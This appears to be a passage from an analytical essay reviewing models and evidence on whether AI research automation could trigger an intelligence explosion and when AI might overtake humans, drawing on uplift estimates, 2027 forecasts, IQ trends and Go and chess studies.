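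Ord thinks nearly all forms of AI research have a minimum generation time, so he considers growth towards infinity less likely than the usual equations suggest. But growth can still be superexponential for a long time. He finds it plausible that the generation time would fall from human towards machine timescales, which would make progress accelerate. Once it reached the minimum, progress would continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate and eventually level off. He also warns that progress could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape, because a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

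This makes evidence of an explosion harder to interpret. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be superexponential, but the measure would remain finite at every date if the pattern continued. A measure can also reach infinity for uninteresting reasons. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might be unable to learn from a few examples or have original ideas. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show more directly whether the loop was getting shorter.

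### More AI researchers, or better ones?

The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His own model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability here means only the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency means how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires a yield above 1 on both.

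Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a yield of 1.07. To estimate capability, he combines METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans, which gives a yield of 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. In 49% of them, both yields were above 1. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

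The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates range from about 9% to 220% a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Many of these explosions would be mild. In Tadepalli's model, the lower of the two yields sets the long-run pace, and that yield exceeded 2.21 in only 2.5% of the simulations. At its central estimate of 1.07, each doubling in the earlier table would take only about 4% less time than the one before.

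The model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. But the model could also be too cautious, because it assumes that AI never takes over every task and counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a more efficient one.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Most of the data behind these estimates are from years when AI did little of the research. In November 2026, Cotra instead started from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. She worked backwards to estimate the uplift, the factor by which AI must have increased what the company's researchers could do.

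Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if methods used to account for two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain. The assumption about computing power seems reasonable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

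Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour would then have to become four to nine times as productive for methods to advance two to three times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially higher or lower.

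A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth far more than ten times as many staff, who would duplicate work and need to coordinate. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

The assumption about experiments has the largest effect on the answer. Ryan Greenblatt used a similar formula earlier in 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He attributed two-thirds of progress to better methods and raised labour to the power 0.55 instead of 0.5, though he considered 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to three estimates of how much AI has sped up overall progress. It doesn't include the extra uplift needed because ideas get harder to find.

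| Overall speed-up | Uplift if labour matters more (0.7) | Greenblatt's best guess (0.55) | Uplift if experiments matter more (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 times | 2.8 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 2 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |

METR attributed to AI a speedup of roughly 1.7 times, out of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. Its estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. Cotra's tenfold figure is therefore possible, but a threefold or fourfold uplift would also fit METR's findings.

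### Can researchers judge their own speed?

Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold uplift, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her own estimate. This agreement would be stronger evidence if people were better at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, but the programmers' mistake was large.

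Earlier reports from Anthropic had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. In April, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from Mythos Preview, but Greenblatt's best guess was only about 1.55-fold. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about what it had asked, and said that a true fourfold uplift would radically shorten his timelines.

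METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift without relying on self-reported productivity. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped only with coding, a simple economic model gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimate depends little on how easily coding and other research work can substitute for each other. The two can't be needed in fixed proportions, though, because the amount of code increased eightfold. With fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled it, since researchers would have had at most twice as much time for everything else.

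Code quality is a bigger problem. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be producing low-value code that they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

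Greenblatt and Kwa thought the true uplift in the spring was about 40% or 60% of the fourfold figure Anthropic reported. The staff's twelvefold figure may be exaggerated by a similar proportion. The true uplift would then be roughly five to eightfold, which would still be enough to double the overall pace on Greenblatt's formula and would mean that real uplift had at least doubled within months. Careful measurements of uplift every few months would be much more informative than another staff survey.

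### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an explosion requires rapid growth to continue through many rounds of improvement, and that people who predict one have not given strong enough reasons to expect this. One of his main reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings.

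Diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent an explosion, because r already includes them. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same period, chip density doubled about 20 times, which implies a yield of nearly 5. If chips could have designed and manufactured their own successors, that yield would have been more than enough for an explosion. But the study's estimate for the whole American economy implies a yield of only about 0.3. Returns diminish in both cases, so whether AI research can produce an explosion depends on how steeply they diminish there.

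The argument from chess ratings is weaker because the rating scale is logarithmic. Ord explains that a steady gain in rating points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Thorstad's doubt about how long growth could continue is harder to answer. Past estimates of r cover a limited range of ability, and r might fall as researchers approach the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. Ord argues mathematically that no measurement over a finite period can establish whether an explosion will continue without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve. An explosion could therefore begin and then stop, and nobody knows whether it would stop slightly or far above human ability.

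### Being good at a task and being good at improvement

The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised a different objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He argued that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. AlphaGo, for example, could beat the world's best Go players but couldn't write a better Go program.

This was a good objection to inferring an explosion from the AI of 2017. It is weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at leading companies and run many of their experiments. Good was also writing specifically about machines that design machines better than people do, so his argument doesn't depend on every skill leading to self-improvement.

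Walsh's distinction still matters because AI research includes many skills. In April, Anthropic said that AI's contribution was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment", and METR found in November that models could not yet design useful new tests for AI systems. If AI keeps improving at programming but not at choosing which ideas to pursue, human judgement will increasingly limit progress. In Tadepalli's terms, efficiency would be rising without enough capability. Evidence that AI is improving on hard-to-score tasks makes a permanent barrier less likely, but judgement may still improve more slowly than coding.

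### Experiments, training runs and factories

Even AI researchers with excellent judgement would need experiments to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson consider limited computing power for experiments one of the main obstacles to an explosion. If research output depends on labour to the power 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, r has to exceed about 1.8 instead of 1 for an explosion. Only one of the central estimates above, the 1.89 for language models, is that high. The estimates may also be too high for a case where computing power stays fixed, because companies were rapidly increasing theirs over the same years, which probably produced some of the progress.

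One good reply is that more efficient software reduces the computing power many experiments need, and better researchers can learn more from each one. Another is that hardware isn't fixed. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which in Greenblatt's formula would by itself raise research output about 1.6-fold a year. An eightfold increase in computing power over two years, combined with a 3.5-fold uplift in labour, would make research about five times as fast. The need for experiments can therefore slow an explosion considerably, and it might prevent a self-sustaining one on fixed hardware, but AI progress could still accelerate sharply while companies keep buying chips.

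Training time is another obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can train at most four in a row each year. But efficiency gains can shorten training as well as improve the result. After a tenfold gain, for example, a company could train the next model in about a third of the time and still have roughly a threefold gain left to improve it. Eth and Davidson considered repeated gains like this, but training time would eventually reach some minimum. Companies can also improve a finished model with further training or better tools. Ord expects the fastest of these methods, which take only seconds, to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

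Physical work is slower still. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process takes decades, and even a brilliant AI would have to build and test the equipment. An explosion in software doesn't depend on physical work, but many of its effects do. AI might go far beyond mathematicians within months but still have to wait years for the results of a medical trial.

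An explosion could also be narrow because so much training relies on checkable answers. Ord points out that even unlimited efficiency might therefore not produce good performance where nobody can score the results reliably.

### Forecasts for 2027

The most prominent forecasts based on this feedback loop come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that wrote *AI 2027*, and have changed repeatedly. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because coding systems had improved faster than he expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026)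 reported little further change.

METR's report on Anthropic then caused a large revision. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

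They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
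| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so the agreement between their dates provides less support than agreement between independent methods would. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one company, and several methods depend on METR's estimate that AI roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. At least two of the five rows use staff reports of uplift. If those reports are too high, or if Anthropic's index exaggerates the recent acceleration, several of the dates would move later.

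The forecasters had not expected this acceleration. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that AI is advancing much faster than these models predicted, though METR's estimate could instead be too high. They offered only preliminary explanations of why their model had been wrong, so its prediction of February 2027 deserves less confidence than the simpler extrapolations.

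Several of those extrapolations continue recent trends without adding any further acceleration from automation, and they still put the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 or 2028. Doubts about whether r is above 1 therefore give little reason to expect that milestone later, but they matter much more for what happens afterwards. In a simple model by Davidson, superintelligence is about a year away if software progress alone can sustain an explosion. If it can't, AI may still surpass the best human researchers in 2027, but experiments and hardware could stretch the next stage over several years.

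## When does AI overtake humans if humans are improving too?

People keep learning and building better tools, so to surpass them, AI has to reach the level they will have by then, not the level they have now. Forecasts of when this will happen usually treat human ability as fixed. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, notes that most models like his set the growth of human intelligence to zero.

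*Life Before Earth* (2013) contains an early version of this argument. It estimates that the "functional complexity" of human civilisation doubles about every 20 years and finds no sign that intelligent machines will replace people. Instead, it predicts that people will combine their minds with technology and become more intelligent.

A rising human frontier does move the crossing point later, and a simple formula gives the delay.

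### Two growth rates

Suppose people are now K times as capable as AI, AI grows at rate g, and people grow at rate h. After t years, AI has grown by a factor of e^(gt) and people by a factor of e^(ht). AI catches up when e^((g − h)t) equals K, which gives:

t = ln K / (g − h)

The table applies this formula to an invented lead of 1,000. Growth compounds continuously, so doubling every year means a rate of 0.69. The last row instead uses a hyperbolic curve, on which AI would become infinitely capable in year 10.

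| AI growth | Wait if humans stand still | If humans grow 2% a year | If humans grow 10% a year | Delay from doubling human ability once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 138 years | 230 years | AI never catches up | 14 years |
| Doubles every year | 10.0 years | 10.3 years | 11.6 years | 1 year |
| Doubles every four months | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| Hyperbolic | 9.99 years | 16 hours longer | 2.3 days longer | 1.8 days |

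In the first three rows, steady human growth multiplies the wait by g/(g − h), however large the lead is. If AI doubles every year, human growth of 2% makes the wait about 3% longer. If AI grows by only 5% a year, the same human growth makes it 67% longer. Human growth of about 3.5% a year, equivalent to the doubling every 20 years in *Life Before Earth*, would lengthen the 10-year wait to 10.5 years and the 138-year wait to 450. So two people who agree on how fast humans are improving can still disagree about whether it matters, if one expects slow AI progress and the other expects fast progress.

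Kendiukhov applied a similar formula to computer hardware, with human growth set to zero. He took a median estimate of the brain's processing speed, which was about 100 times that of a leading supercomputer, and assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months. On those figures, computers match the brain after about ten years, or around 2030. Human improvement of 2% a year would delay this by only about five months.

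The size of the lead affects the date much more. Kendiukhov cites estimates of brain speed ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ calculations a second. At the low end, computers had already overtaken the brain, while at the high end they would need about 40 years. Each tenfold error in the lead moves the date by just under five years. Processing speed is also a poor measure of capability, and Kendiukhov offers the calculation only as an illustration. In his model, more intelligent engineers also make AI grow faster, so human progress could make AI overtake humans sooner.

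### What one leap in human ability buys

A new drug or teaching method might raise human ability once without changing how fast it grows afterwards. If such a leap doubled human ability, AI would need about one extra doubling time to catch up, assuming people otherwise improve slowly.

METR's time horizon, for example, measures tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. If everyone became twice as fast overnight, an eight-hour task would become a four-hour task, and every model's horizon would halve. At METR's latest doubling time, AI horizons would return to their previous length in 3.6 months.

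In chess, for example, the best human rating has risen slightly since computers passed it in 2006. If people had made that gain by then, they would have stayed ahead for about eight months longer.

On the hyperbolic curve in the table, AI reaches 1,000 times its starting level 3.65 days before the date when it would become infinite, and 2,000 times its starting level 1.8 days later. Doubling human ability from 1,000 to 2,000 times AI's starting level therefore delays the point at which AI overtakes humans by less than two days, and even a millionfold improvement would delay it by less than four.

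The delay is so short because AI overtakes humans near the end of its growth curve. If people started with only twice AI's ability, AI would overtake them in year 5, and doubling human ability would postpone that to year 7.5. Human improvement can therefore delay the crossing by years even when AI grows hyperbolically, provided that AI reaches human level while it is still growing slowly. The delay could also be longer if AI's growth, which must level off eventually, did so near human level.

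If AI capability jumps suddenly, human improvement delays the overtaking very little unless it takes people above the level AI jumps to. Suppose AI doubles every year from a level of 1 and has reached 32 by year 5, when a new method lifts it to 5,000 in a day. People at 1,000 lose their lead that day, and so do people who have doubled their ability to 2,000. People at 6,000 would stay ahead for about three more months if AI kept doubling every year, or for more than three and a half years if its growth then fell to 5% a year.

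All these examples assume that "twice as capable" has a definite meaning, but capability has no natural unit. Changing the scale changes the size of a human improvement without moving the crossing date. For instance, squaring every score turns a twofold improvement into a fourfold one. Describing a human improvement by how much AI progress would cancel it out, such as six months' worth, is therefore clearer than using a percentage.

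### Adding to the brain as AI advances

If people could keep adding to their brains, they might keep pace with AI rather than just delay the point when it overtakes them. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models two ways of doing this. A brain-machine interface connects the brain to a computer. A brain organoid is brain tissue grown from stem cells, which surgeons would join to the person's own brain.

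In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially while the natural human brain stays at a fixed level. Nobody needs augmentation until AI reaches that level, at a date Kitamura calls t₁. After t₁, people can compete only by adding an interface, an organoid or both. At a later date, t₂, AI surpasses what people can achieve with interfaces alone, and they then need organoids, with or without interfaces. Kitamura assumes that people adopt only as much augmentation as they need to stay competitive.

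Interfaces reach a limit in this model because Kitamura assumes that a person's consent is authentic only if their own brain does the thinking that determines it. The brain can exchange only so much information with a machine, so beyond some point a more powerful machine doesn't help. Organoids avoid this limit because they count as part of the brain, but Kitamura assumes that larger ones pose a greater risk to the person's sense of identity. He favours combining the two, since an interface could supply some of the extra capacity, so the organoid could be smaller.

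Kitamura doesn't estimate either date, but the crossing formula shows how long the middle stage might last. If interfaces could raise human ability tenfold at most, AI whose ability doubled every year would match that gain in 3.3 years, or in one year if it doubled every 3.6 months.

The weakest part of the model is the inference that people can keep up with AI because augmentation has no upper limit. Ten years after t₁, AI that doubles every year would be 1,024 times as capable as a natural brain. To match it, a person would need additions worth 1,023 brains. If capacity rose in proportion to the amount of tissue, the organoid would weigh about 1.4 tonnes. Kitamura acknowledges that the speed of augmentation is crucial and leaves it to future research. But the conclusion that people can remain competitive depends on that speed, because technology with no upper limit still falls behind if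 it improves by 10% a year while AI doubles.

The limit on interfaces is also more ethical than technical. Kitamura's model allows an interface to add any amount of processing, so people willing to let a machine make their decisions would not be held back at t₂. But it would then be unclear whether they were keeping up with AI or the AI was doing the work.

Treating the natural human level as constant also makes t₁ too early, because education and ordinary tools can raise what people accomplish without changing their brains. This error is small if AI grows fast, but if AI grew by only a few per cent a year, the error could be longer than the whole period in which interfaces are enough.

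### All human thinking against all AI thinking

Even if no single AI surpassed the best person, a very large number of AI systems might do more intellectual work than all people combined. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) claim that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. They measure AI's contribution to research by the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match it.

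Their calculation multiplies two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words) with GPT-3.5, but less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. The amount of hardware available for running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, the two trends would allow companies to run 25 times as many copies each year, which is growth of 2,400%. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, so the growth rate for AI would be at least 600 times higher.

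That ratio overstates the difference because it compares annual percentages, and AI's growth compounds many times within a year. At these rates, AI labour doubles about every 11 weeks and human labour about every 18 years. Measured by doubling time, AI labour is growing about 80 times as fast.

When AI overtakes humans also depends on how far behind it is now, so neither ratio alone gives a date. If AI now did a thousandth as much research as people, and its output grew 25-fold a year while theirs stayed constant, it would catch up in about 2.1 years. The 4% annual growth in human researchers would delay this by only about ten days.

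Critics object that the calculation counts AI's gains from more hardware and better software, but not human researchers' gains from the better computers and programs they use each year. This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but it has little effect on the date when AI overtakes humans. If each researcher also became 10% more productive every year, AI would overtake them only about three and a half weeks later. Human productivity would have to grow many times faster to delay that date by a year.

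A more damaging objection is that the AI trends may not continue. They also depend on one another, since companies would probably buy less hardware if their models stopped improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in the web version of their paper that the returns from training larger models may be falling, but argue that total research effort would still grow much faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. In that case AI labour would grow by about 24% a year. Starting from a thousandth of the human total, it would catch up in 32 years if the number of human researchers stayed the same and in 39 years if that number grew by 4% a year. Human growth would therefore delay the crossover by seven years, compared with ten days if the AI trends continued.

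The 25-fold figure may also be too high. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that prices fall because of competition and cheaper chips as well as more efficient software. They combine separate estimates for chips, spending and software into a conservative estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AI that starts at a thousandth of human research would take three years to match it, and growth in the number of human researchers would add less than three weeks. The result is much the same because even tenfold growth is extremely fast by human standards.

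### Enough copies, but of what?

Existing hardware may already be enough to run more AI workers than there are human researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, which the researchers treat as one day of human work. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would do the work of 20 million human researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with about ten million human researchers worldwide.

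This estimate assumes that AI can do an expert's work and that doing so costs no more than running today's models. Neither is true of all research yet. But if a model met both conditions, total AI research could overtake the human total almost as soon as the company put the model to work. The crossing would then look more sudden than gradual. Doubling the number of human researchers, which takes 18 years at 4% annual growth, might not delay it at all.

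The copies would also have to make up for one another's weaknesses. Tadepalli's model, in which AI can do only some research tasks, puts a ceiling on what any number of copies can add:

Maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human research labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, an unlimited supply of AI that could do half of all tasks would raise research output about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of tasks, output would rise about 370-fold.

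Human growth keeps its full value at this ceiling because doubling L doubles the maximum. People would do only the tasks that AI couldn't, so each additional person would ease the bottleneck. Comparing total human and AI labour can therefore make human progress look irrelevant when it still limits what the two can achieve together. Once AI can do every task, the ceiling disappears and only the quantity of labour matters.

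### Moving the human standard

The date AI overtakes humans also depends on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Including everyone would lower the bar. As *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, a sample of all ages and health conditions contains babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. A standard based on everyone would also move as the population changed, even if no individual became more or less capable.

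At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large organisations instead of individuals. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI that starts out equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, then overtakes the world's ten million researchers, and eventually all eight billion people. At 25-fold annual growth, AI would overtake the researchers after 1.4 years and everyone after 3.5. At fivefold growth, the rate in their conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human research effort, this would take about three and seven years. Choosing the most demanding of these standards therefore delays the point at which AI surpasses humans by a few years, far more than ordinary growth in the number of researchers does.

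Letting people use AI changes the overtaking date most, because their ability then rises with AI's. In another invented example, AI starts a thousandfold behind people and doubles in capability every year, but people who use it become twice as capable each time it becomes four times as capable. AI working alone would then take 20 years to overtake them, instead of the ten it would take if they didn't improve. It would take 100 years if people gained nine doublings for every ten of AI's, and it would never happen if they gained as many doublings as AI, however fast AI improved.

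## How fast is human capability growing, and does AI raise it or erode it?

The crossing-point formula needs a rate of human improvement, and that rate depends on whether people may use tools. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) uses the median wage to measure what an hour of human labour is worth. That wage has grown more than tenfold since 1820, or a little over 1% a year. Much of this growth comes from better tools, because an employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel.

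Philosophers sometimes distinguish such tools from real enhancement. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives the example of a calculator, which helps a person multiply correctly without making them better at mathematics. AI could therefore increase what people accomplish with tools while reducing what they can do without them.

### A century of rising test scores

Intelligence tests come closer to measuring unaided ability. Publishers scale each test so that the average score is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Later generations taking the same test usually score higher, a pattern called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the gain at about three points a decade over the past century. *Generational IQ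 test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports larger gains for solving unfamiliar problems (three to four points) than for using learned knowledge (two points).

If IQ scores rise by three points a decade, an average person today would score about 130 by the standards of a century ago, higher than about 98% of people then. Few people believe that general intelligence has risen that much. *To g or Not to g?* describes the resulting dispute. Some researchers call the gains "hollow" because they think people have become better at particular kinds of question, not more intelligent overall. Others reply that better living conditions let people specialise, so we should expect uneven gains.

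Psychologists infer general ability, or g, from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. In Austria, this tendency weakened between 2005 and 2018 even as scores rose, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*. That fits the specialisation account, but it also makes a higher total score weaker evidence of higher general ability.

In several countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. One review found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a later synthesis found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1990s, when their arithmetic and vocabulary results began to drop sharply. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* lists possible reasons, including vocabulary tests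 full of outdated words and reliance on digital tools for calculation. A fall in scores may therefore reflect an outdated test or a skill people no longer practise more than a loss of general ability.

Average IQ scores are also a poor guide to the best human performance. If everyone gained 15 points, the share of people above 145 would rise about 17-fold, but in Denmark the gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were largest among people with low scores. Gains like that raise the level AI has to reach to surpass an ordinary person, but barely affect the level of the best people. IQ gains are also slow. In the roughly two years AI took to go from ordinary to expert results in competition mathematics, the Flynn effect at its usual pace would have added 0.6 IQ points.

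### Go and chess players after AI overtook them

Professional Go players provide a cleaner test of how AI affects people's own ability, because records of their games go back decades and AI overtook them within about a year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. In each position, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move and estimated how much lower the player's chance of winning was after the human move than after KataGo's. If the chance was three percentage points lower, the human move scored 97.

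The quality of human Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became widely available in 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6, so the difference nearly disappeared.

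Memorising the programs' moves may explain part of Go players' improvement, but it can't easily explain all of it. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50 too, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before.

There is also good evidence that access to AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study of Korean professionals who lacked access to the new programs during their military service. They didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. Another study described in the paper found that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players improved more.

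People learned from AI but didn't catch up with it. No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself from scratch, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

Chess players improved more gradually. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The top 20 players' decisions improved slowly, with no sudden gain when neural-network programs arrived in the late 2010s. The best players under 20 did improve abruptly around 1999, when they could get strong programs and large collections of games at home. Kasparov (2010) notes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster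 stood until 1991, and that players then broke it twenty times by 2010.

The difference probably depends on how much stronger the new programs were than the ones players had before. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs were far weaker than top professionals, so professionals could learn little from them. Chess players already had superhuman programs, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that neural networks raised those programs' ratings by less than 30 points. Experts seem to have improved sharply when AI first became good enough to teach them, and much less with each later improvement in AI.

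The chess study may also miss some of what players learned, because it scores them by agreement with a program that assumes both sides will play perfectly. Some younger grandmasters exploit this assumption by choosing moves that are psychologically difficult for a human opponent, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Such a move might be the best choice against a person and still lower the player's score.

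People may also be able to learn some of what AI has discovered on its own. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* tried to extract ideas that AlphaZero used but people didn't know. Four leading grandmasters became better at positions illustrating these ideas after studying AlphaZero's moves. The study was very small and didn't show that they won more games.

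### When people and chess programs played as a team

In freestyle chess, players may use any program they like, and a team of people and programs is called a centaur. In the first large tournament, in 2005, six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. A grandmaster with a weaker machine "completely outclassed" the only program that had qualified without human help, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Two low-rated amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating several teams of strong grandmasters (*Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, ChessBase, 2005). Skill at using the programs could therefore matter more than skill at chess.

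Two years later, a 32-processor machine playing on its own won the qualifying stage of the series' sixth tournament. A human-led team won the final, and the machine came sixth (*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel, 2007).

Individual tournament results depend partly on luck and hardware, so the computer chess researcher Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later program to judge 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by programs playing alone between 2005 and 2008. The centaurs had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the later program's choices, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the programs playing alone. The human advantage was therefore less clear than the tournament victories suggest, even in the best years for centaurs.

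*What are humans still good for?* (2013), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains how people could help chess programs. They could decide which lines of play deserved more computing time, set traps for a particular opposing program, or notice where two programs disagreed and have both analyze the position further. According to the post, most of these advantages would probably shrink as programs improved. People could still help when they had a day for each move, but they had long since stopped adding anything in games lasting a minute or less, and some players thought the same was now true of 90-minute games.

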